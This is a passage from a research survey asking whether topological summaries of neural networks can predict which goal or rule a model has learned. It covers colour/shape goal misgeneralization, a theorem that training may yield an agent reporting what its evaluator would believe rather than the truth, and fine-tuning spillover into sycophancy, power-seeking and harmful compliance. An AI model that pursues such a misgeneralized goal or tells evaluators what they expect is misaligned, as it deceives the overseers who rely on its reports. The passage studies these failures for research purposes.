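*Inverse Problems in Topological Persistence* (Oudot and Solomon, 2018) describes an even more detailed summary, the persistent homology transform. It sweeps across a shape from every direction and computes a barcode for each sweep, and together these barcodes determine the shape exactly. But the color network and the shape network produce the same set of points, so the transform would be the same for both.

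### What the training data leave open

People often compute barcodes from inputs that resemble the training data, which here means only red stars and blue circles. Each network then gives two points and one finite bar. The bar has length 2.83 for the network that encodes both features and 2 for the others, but rescaling the activations and the readout would remove this difference in length.

The training data also can't determine the rule. Suppose the output is a · color + b · shape. For red stars the output has to be 1, so a + b = 1, and blue circles give the same condition. For a red circle the output is a − b, which is 1 if the network follows color (a = 1, b = 0) and −1 if it follows shape (a = 0, b = 1). Training fixes a + b but not a − b. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, in their linear networks, the hidden activations on the training data give no information about the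 error on a second dataset.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem for AI agents in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. Two objectives diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for one is very bad for the other. "Accept stars" and "accept red things" meet both conditions.

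Friedl and colleagues prove that if training may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, it may produce one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. As in the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an agent that is optimal for the wrong objective everywhere is also optimal for the right one during training, so the feedback gives no reason to reject it.

They apply this to the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. An evaluator rewards answers it judges true. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider true. For example, a system trained to judge code from an engineer's correct labels might learn to predict the engineer's opinion rather than whether the code is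 correct. The two would differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agents are ideal. They choose an optimal policy for every distribution considered, which real networks don't.
- As far as the developers know, training is equally open to every agent that is optimal on the training distributions. Someone who knew that the training method favors shape over color could not apply the theorem.
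- The feedback depends only on what the developers can observe, and in particular on the agent's behavior and not on its internal workings.
- For the result about honesty, questions ask for the value of some variable, and the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

The theorem also shows only that training *may* produce the wrong agent, not how likely this is. It doesn't rule out detecting such an agent from its activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability methods. But the theorem does imply that a useful summary must use something other than behavior in training, such as inputs on which the rules disagree or knowledge of what training tends to produce.

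### Keeping track of the inputs

A summary that records which point came from which input can distinguish the color network from the shape network. The simplest way is to compute a barcode for the red inputs alone. In the color network, the red star and the red circle map to the same point, so the only finite bar has length zero. In the shape network, they map to points 2 apart, so the bar has length 2.

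In *Mixup Barcodes*, Wagner, Arustamyan and colleagues measure how two groups of points interact. They compute the barcode of one group, add the points of the other group, and record how much earlier each bar ends, which is that bar's mixup. Suppose the activations are slightly noisy and the shape network puts two red stars at 0.9 and 1.1 and a blue star at 1.0. The two red points merge at 0.2 on their own but at 0.1 once the blue point is added, so half of the bar is mixup. In the color network, the blue star would be near −1, so the mixup would be zero.

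Their experiments grouped images by the class the network had to predict. They trained a five-layer network on three classes of MNIST, where it reached 99% accuracy, and on three classes of CIFAR-10, where it reached 76%. Mixup dropped quickly during training on MNIST but stayed much higher on CIFAR-10. With this grouping, mixup tracks how well a network separates the classes it was trained to predict. To find out whether the network uses color, a researcher has to suspect color first and group the inputs by it.

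Another method, representation topology divergence, compares two networks on the same inputs. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, point out that common ways of comparing barcodes discard the pairing between inputs, whereas this method uses it. The H0 version is

divergence(w, w′) = T(w) − T(min(w, w′))

Here w and w′ are the tables of distances in the two networks, the minimum takes the smaller distance for each pair of inputs, and T is the length of the shortest tree that connects all the inputs.

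In the color network, two pairs of inputs have distance 0 and the shortest tree has length 2. The same is true in the shape network, but for different pairs. In the table of minimum distances, the red star is at distance 0 from the red circle (same color) and the blue star (same shape). The blue circle is also at distance 0 from the blue star (same color) and the red circle (same shape). The shortest tree for this table therefore has length 0, so the divergence is 2. The divergence between two identical color networks is 0.

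The method therefore succeeds where ordinary barcodes fail, but with three limitations:

- It shows that two networks differ, not which of them has the intended goal. For that, one of them has to be a reference network whose rule is already known.
- It depends on scale. If one color network has activations of ±2 and another ±1, the divergence from the first to the second is also 2, although they follow the same rule. Researchers usually rescale the distances first, and Wang and Hu propose a score between −1 and 1 that compares only the order in which points merge.
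- It fails on training data. With only red stars and blue circles, the color and shape networks have the same distances and the divergence is 0.

The correlation between the two tables of distances would also distinguish the goals here, since it is 1 for two color networks and −0.5 for a color network and a shape network. Ballester and colleagues report that the topological divergence between trained models correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed, although they say more experiments are needed. But similar activations don't guarantee similar functions. Using tables of this kind, Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look particularly similar even to each other.

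### Including the readout

None of these comparisons helps with the network that encodes both features, because its hidden activations are the same whichever feature the readout uses. The outputs do depend on the readout, but their barcodes are also identical, because either readout gives two outputs of 1 and two of −1.

A barcode of the weights has the same problem, even though the weights completely determine what the network does. The version that follows color has a strong path from the color input through one hidden neuron to the output, while the version that follows shape has an equally strong path from the shape input instead. If the inputs aren't labeled, the two weight graphs are the same, so their neural persistence is also the same.

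If we do keep track of the inputs, we can tell the two versions apart by their outputs, since one accepts the red circle and the other rejects it. But then we have just tested the network on a red circle, and a barcode adds nothing to the result.

Topology might help more when the output is a long series of actions. Suppose we move the coin in many CoinRun levels and record where each run ends. The end points of an agent that seeks the coin will be scattered across the levels, while those of an agent that runs to the right will mostly lie near the right-hand end. Even a barcode without labels could show this difference, because the two goals don't mirror each other as color and shape do. But the variance of the end points would also show it, and both measurements require moving the coin.

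### Counting the features that survive

An ordinary barcode does distinguish the network that encodes both features from the other two. With all four kinds of input, that network's barcode has three H0 bars of length 2 and a loop, while each of the others has a single H0 bar of length 2. This can be useful, because a network that has discarded shape by this layer can't follow shape, whatever the later layers do. The barcode shows that a feature is missing, but not whether it is the intended one. If both features are present, it doesn't show which one the network uses.

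Counting clumps is also harder in realistic networks. With k independent two-valued features, there are 2^k clumps, so ten features give 1,024, and the test data must include every combination. Weakly encoded features may disappear in the noise. If two features explain 50% and 5% of the variance, as in the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, the second feature's two values are only about a third as far apart as the first's. In such cases, it may be better to count directions, which the participation ratio does without a barcode. The ratio is 2 for the square and 1 for the other two networks.

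A barcode could also identify which feature a network uses if the candidate features differ in topology. With three colors and two shapes, a network that used only color would produce three clumps, and one that used only shape would produce two. The forum post *topological data analysis and mechanistic interpretability* cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that some features in language models, such as days of the week, form a circle. A long H1 bar might therefore indicate that a network has kept a cyclic feature.

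The same post reports that topological methods give limited insight into language models when applied to raw weights or activations. Its examples use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, and a graph that groups similar features. The graph became readable once each group was labeled with the words that most often triggered it, so much of the meaning came from the labels, as with the colored shapes.

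### Predicting a goal without identifying it

A summary can help predict a network's goal without determining it. Suppose half the networks trained on the colored shapes follow color and half follow shape, and total persistence is high in 80% of those that follow color but only 30% of those that follow shape. A high value then raises the probability that a network follows color from 50% to 73%. The summary is still useful if the two kinds of network sometimes have identical barcodes, as in the example, as long as this doesn't happen too often.

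Such a correlation can arise only if training treats the two features differently, which it often does. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks tend to learn simple features first, and that features learned early take up more of the variance. If color is easier to learn than shape, networks that follow color may end up with a recognizable pattern of bars. But the early feature also takes up more of the variance in networks that use both features equally, and training a network on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. The pattern may therefore reflect the order in which a network learned the features rather than the rule it follows.

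Braun and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect activations to reflect the task. Among their linear networks, in those that best withstand random noise in the weights, the training data completely determine how the activations for the training inputs are arranged, apart from rotations and reflections. But a network that follows color and one that follows shape have the same training inputs and the same correct answers. If both withstand noise as well as possible, their activations for those inputs are the same distances apart and have identical barcodes, so the barcodes can't distinguish the two rules.

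Any remaining correlation has to be measured on networks whose rules someone has already tested on red circles or blue stars. The correlation may not hold for networks trained differently. For instance, a different learning rate can change the length of the bars without changing the rule.

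## What has actually predicted the goal or rule a model follows?

Researchers have predicted the goals and rules models follow without topology, using attention patterns, training history, readable policies and the behavior of similar models. No published study appears to apply persistent homology to agents known to pursue the wrong goal. The closest work in reinforcement learning, *TopoExplore* (2026), uses loops in the set of states an agent has visited to guide its exploration, which helps train the agent but doesn't reveal its goal. The closest work on alignment, by Malhotra and colleagues, follows language models through fine-tuning.

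### Counting parentheses or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because it contained only strings on which they agree. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "())())", but only the counting rule accepts "())(". The test data were 1,000 strings of this last kind, on which the rules disagree.

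The models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. For each of the 18 combinations, the researchers trained 15 copies that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but their answers on the test strings varied widely. Sixty-six models accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, which is close to the nesting rule. Another 18 gave answers that depended only on the first symbol, a rule that would have failed in training. The rest fell between the extremes. Changing only the starting weights or the data order could change the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

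Li and colleagues tried to predict the rule without using test strings by examining how each head distributes its attention at the end of a familiar string. They call a position a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. In "())())", the third, fifth and sixth positions are violations. If a head gives each of them an attention weight of 0.2 and every other parenthesis 0.1, a threshold of 0.15 separates violations from the rest, so the head tracks violations in this string. A head that gives violations the lower weights also tracks them.

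They call a head hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. They expected models with such a head to follow the nesting rule, because only that rule depends on violations. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most test strings. But 32% of the models that rejected most test strings had no such head.

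### What attention adds to the training settings

One-layer models never learned the nesting rule and never had hierarchical heads, so the presence of a head partly just reveals a model's depth. Li and colleagues therefore compared three predictors on models left out of the fit:

- whether the model has a hierarchical head;
- 15 attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the total weight on the last tenth of the string, combined by a random forest (an average of many decision trees);
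- the training settings alone, meaning depth, number of heads and weight decay.

The table shows the AUC for ranking models that follow nesting above those that don't, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Random selection of models left out | All models with one depth and weight decay left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
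| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first test, anyone who knows the settings has no need to examine attention, much as the ratio of learning rate to batch size made PH dimension unnecessary. The design of the second test almost guarantees that the settings predict poorly. The models in each left-out group share the same depth and weight decay, so their settings differ only in the number of heads, which hardly affects the rule. The 0.73 and 0.75 therefore measure what attention adds once the important settings are fixed. The gain is real but moderate, since the predictors still rank about one pair in four in the wrong order.

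The attention statistics did as well as the hierarchical heads, even though they are defined without reference to violations or nesting. This is encouraging for topology because it means a useful summary doesn't have to be built around a suspected rule, though it must be fitted to other models whose rules are known. A barcode of the attention weights might work the same way, but it would have to outperform 15 numbers that are very easy to compute.

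Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million weights each, that turn English statements into questions. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" begins with "Does", the main verb's auxiliary. A model that moves the first auxiliary to the front would produce a question beginning with "Doesn't". In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main one. The researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that give the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

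These 79 models share the same settings and differ essentially only in random seed, so the settings can't explain the result. The AUC was 0.76 for the heads and 0.72 for the attention statistics, which the researchers refitted to these models. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly used the main auxiliary in the test. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models did too. Predicting the rule from whether a model has such a head would then be right for about 72% of the models, compared with 67% for always predicting the main auxiliary.

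### Patterns that predict a rule without producing it

An attention head whose presence predicts that a model follows the nesting rule need not help the model apply it. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in the parentheses models spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. As expected, models with heads that consistently favor violations then followed the nesting rule less closely. Sign-matching heads favor violations only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise favor the other positions. Their presence predicts nesting across models, but models with these heads followed the rule more closely after the change, so the heads had been interfering with it.

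The reversal appears when the researchers sort the heads by their behavior on test strings. When they sort them by their behavior on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, removing the attention patterns tends to weaken nesting for both kinds of head. One reason is that a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings switch to favoring violations on test strings. In the English models, removing the predictive heads' patterns changed the results by less than one percentage point.

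A topological summary could likewise be useful without describing the mechanism behind a rule, but its correlation with the rule may disappear when someone trains models differently. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It imagines a neuron that responds to doctors in training data where all doctors are men and all men are doctors. Nobody can tell from examples like these whether the neuron represents the profession or the gender. The heads that switch on unfamiliar strings are a real case of this problem.

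### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young predict a maze agent's preferences without examining its network at all. They trained a further 190 agents, adding distractors (objects that earn no reward) to the mazes, which brought the total to 298. The 89.73% accuracy they achieved with one score per object is an average over this full set, and it leaves out pairs that an agent chose almost equally often. To fit those scores, they had to observe each agent in the test mazes. Their method for predicting scores from the training history alone, called latent policy gradients, has five steps:

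1. Describe every object by its color and shape, using four colors and six shapes.
2. Represent the agent by ten adjustable numbers instead of its 4.8 million weights. A matrix S, which is the same for all agents, converts the ten numbers into a value for each color and shape. An object's value v is the sum of its color's value and its shape's value.
3. Convert values into choices. In a maze with objects a and b, the probability of reaching a first is exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1). The 1 in the denominator accounts for reaching neither object.
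4. Simulate the training history. For each stage, change the ten numbers in 100 small steps that increase p + τ·h(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The second term keeps p from getting too close to 1. Each stage starts from the numbers at which the previous one ended.
5. Choose S, τ and the starting value so that the predicted choices match those of agents that have already been tested. This means fitting 57 numbers in total.

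After the fit, steps 1 to 4 give predictions for any new training history.

If a stage without distractors runs until the values stop changing, the goal's final value is 1/τ. In the simplest case, where training on one feature doesn't affect the others, the goal's color and shape share the increase in value in proportion to their strengths, which measure how readily the network learns to value each feature. Suppose all values start at zero and τ is 0.5, so the goal's final value is 2. Red has strength 4, and crosses and rings each have strength 9. After training on a red cross, red is worth 2 · 4/13 = 0.62 and crosses are worth 2 · 9/13 = 1.38. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent should reach the cross first 58% of the time, the ring first 27% of the time, and neither 15% of the time.

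Now we train the same agent on a red ring. This goal is already worth 0.62 because it is red, so its value only has to rise by 1.38. Red rises to 1.04 and rings rise to 0.96. Rings gain less than the 1.38 they would have gained in a first stage, because red already supplied part of the value. Crosses stay at 1.38, so the agent should still prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though it was trained on rings most recently.

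Brown and Young observed these effects in their real agents. Values from the first stage persisted, features that appeared in both goals became more valuable, and new features gained less value when they appeared alongside a familiar one. In the fitted model, the strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, which is also the color of the maze walls.

### How well the history predicts

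The table shows the average error on training histories that Brown and Young left out of the fit. They measured this error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for perfect predictions.

| Prediction | Random quarter of histories left out | Two-stage histories, fitted on one-stage | Histories with distractors, fitted on those without |
|---|---|---|---|
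| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Fitting a separate score for every object to each agent's observed choices instead gives an error of 0.092, the lowest that such scores can reach. Latent policy gradients therefore closes almost four fifths of the gap between guessing and that minimum. The result in the second column is the most impressive, because the method had been fitted only to agents that had learned a single goal.

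Brown and Young acknowledge that the order of the stages matters surprisingly little. Most of the method's success seems to come from knowing which colors and shapes were ever part of a goal. To be useful, a topological summary of a maze agent would have to improve on predictions made from those colors and shapes alone.

When fit to all 298 agents, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The 79.03% is the fairer comparison with the 89.73% for scores based on observation, which also exclude those episodes. Both of the method's figures come from agents used in the fit, but this probably makes little difference, since leaving out a quarter of the histories barely increased the error.

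Although the method uses only 57 numbers, Brown and Young had to run hundreds of agents in 276 kinds of test maze and know in advance that color and shape were the features to describe. They trained only one agent per history, so they couldn't measure how much the random seed contributes to the remaining errors.

### The same training with a different seed

A prediction based only on training history will be the same for two agents with the same history, even if they learned different goals by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They simplified the color-and-shape maze test from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), trained over 1,000 agents and ran more than 10 million test episodes.

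In their first experiment, 100 agents learned to find a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes. The researchers then put each agent in 1,000 mazes that contained a yellow gem and a line of another color. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem, so they seemed to care about color more than shape. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most of these agents still navigated well.

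This happens because an agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line in the red grid, the green grid or both. If it uses only the green grid, a green line looks exactly like a yellow one, and a red line on a black background is invisible. In mazes with black backgrounds, the agents' preferences between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line.

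The apparent choice between color and shape was thus largely an arbitrary choice of color channel. Few designers would have put "a line in the green channel" on a list of possible goals, so a method that depends on such a list could miss it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line. Only one of them, a competent agent, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A goal this rare will be hard to predict with any predictor fitted to a population of agents, topological or not.

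Internal measurements still have their clearest advantage over training history when agents are trained with identical settings but different seeds, because whatever distinguishes their goals must be in the trained weights. A barcode could in principle detect this difference. But if the cause is a color channel, comparing the sizes of the first-layer weights attached to the red and green grids might be enough.

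### Policies that people can read

People who can read a model's policy can discover a rule they didn't expect, without starting from a list of candidate rules. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method for training agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about what the agent observes. People often obtain such trees by training a neural network and then fitting a tree to its behavior, but the tree may act differently from the network. SYMPOL applies reinforcement learning to the tree itself, so people read the same policy that the agent follows. After pruning, the trees had about 50 nodes on average.

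The paper includes a case study on goal misgeneralization, which is also a section of Marton's thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026). The agent has to cross a small grid to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. The agent solves this level reliably, but its tree contains no rule for finding the goal, only rules for avoiding lava and for keeping an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall.

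The experimenters then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as one might have expected from reading the tree. Neural networks failed in the same way, but there was no comparable way to anticipate this from their weights. After the experimenters retrained the agent with random positions, its new tree did include rules for recognizing the goal and walking to it, and the agent solved the randomized levels.

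By Shah and colleagues' definition, getting stuck looks more like a capability failure than a goal failure. But the tree still showed the wrong rule before anyone moved the goal. A tree like this would probably be just as informative about an agent that competently runs to the right in CoinRun.

A readable tree is hard to get for such an agent. CoinRun agents see images, and Marton notes that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text. Even on a simple lunar landing task, SYMPOL's trees scored −57 on average, compared with 241 for a neural network. Trees fitted to an already trained network scored −150 at best. We can't trust a fitted tree to describe the network's goal if it can't land the spacecraft as the network does.

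### Predicting side effects in language models

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) published the newest comparison of predictors for language models, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking, and fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time. They then measured how much each of the other traits changed, which they call spillover. For instance, fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The table shows how well several predictors ranked these changes.

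| Predictor of spillover | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning applied to the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average change after fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |

The third predictor, a general change that Hunter and colleagues call drift, does surprisingly well given that it ignores which trait the fine-tuning targeted. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the three models, drift mostly moved the traits back towards those of the base model. Across the 24 traits, the correlation between drift and the difference from the base model was 0.88.

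Drift could easily make a topological summary look more predictive than it is. Malhotra and colleagues found that barcodes mostly reflected how much fine-tuning had changed a model. A barcode that tracked the return to the base model might correlate with many traits without containing any information about the trait being trained. Subtracting the average change before computing the correlation would remove this effect.

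The correlations are somewhat uncertain because Hunter and colleagues used one random seed per run, some traits overlap, and an example of one trait usually contains traces of others. Part of the 0.71 correlation may therefore come from the shared training examples rather than from a similarity between the models.

### What a topological summary would have to beat

The methods differ considerably in what they require.

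| Method | Knowledge of possible rules | Other models | Training history | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads (Li and colleagues) | Both candidate rules | Needed to check that the sign works | No | Attention on familiar inputs |
| Attention statistics (Li and colleagues) | Test inputs that separate the rules | 150 with known rules in the main test | No | Attention on familiar inputs |
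| Latent policy gradients (Brown and Young) | List of relevant features | Hundreds, tested after the shift | Yes | No |
| Readable trees (Marton) | Only the intended goal | None | No | The policy must be a tree |
| Same training on other models (Hunter and colleagues) | List of traits to measure | At least one, trained the same way | Yes | No |

Two methods from earlier sections also belong in this comparison. Finding clusters of BERT copies, as Juneja and colleagues did, requires many models and some out-of-distribution examples. Computing the distance that Li, Dai and colleagues used to predict emergent misalignment requires only the original model and the harmful dataset.

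A topological summary would have much the same requirements as the attention statistics, so it would be no easier to apply and would have to predict better. For the parentheses models, it would need an AUC above 0.75 among models with the same depth and weight decay. For maze agents, it would need to predict differences between agents with the same history. For fine-tuned language models, it would need to predict changes beyond the drift.

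The researchers learned which rule each parentheses model follows by running it on 1,000 strings, which is quicker than computing barcodes and much more reliable than any of the predictors. Direct testing is therefore the better choice when someone can produce inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. An indirect summary is most valuable when nobody has thought of the wrong rule, as with the color channels. But then there are no models labeled with that rule to fit the summary to, so a summary fitted to known rules would have to work for unknown ones. Li and colleagues came closest to testing this when they moved from parentheses to English questions, but they had to define a new kind of head and refit the attention statistics.
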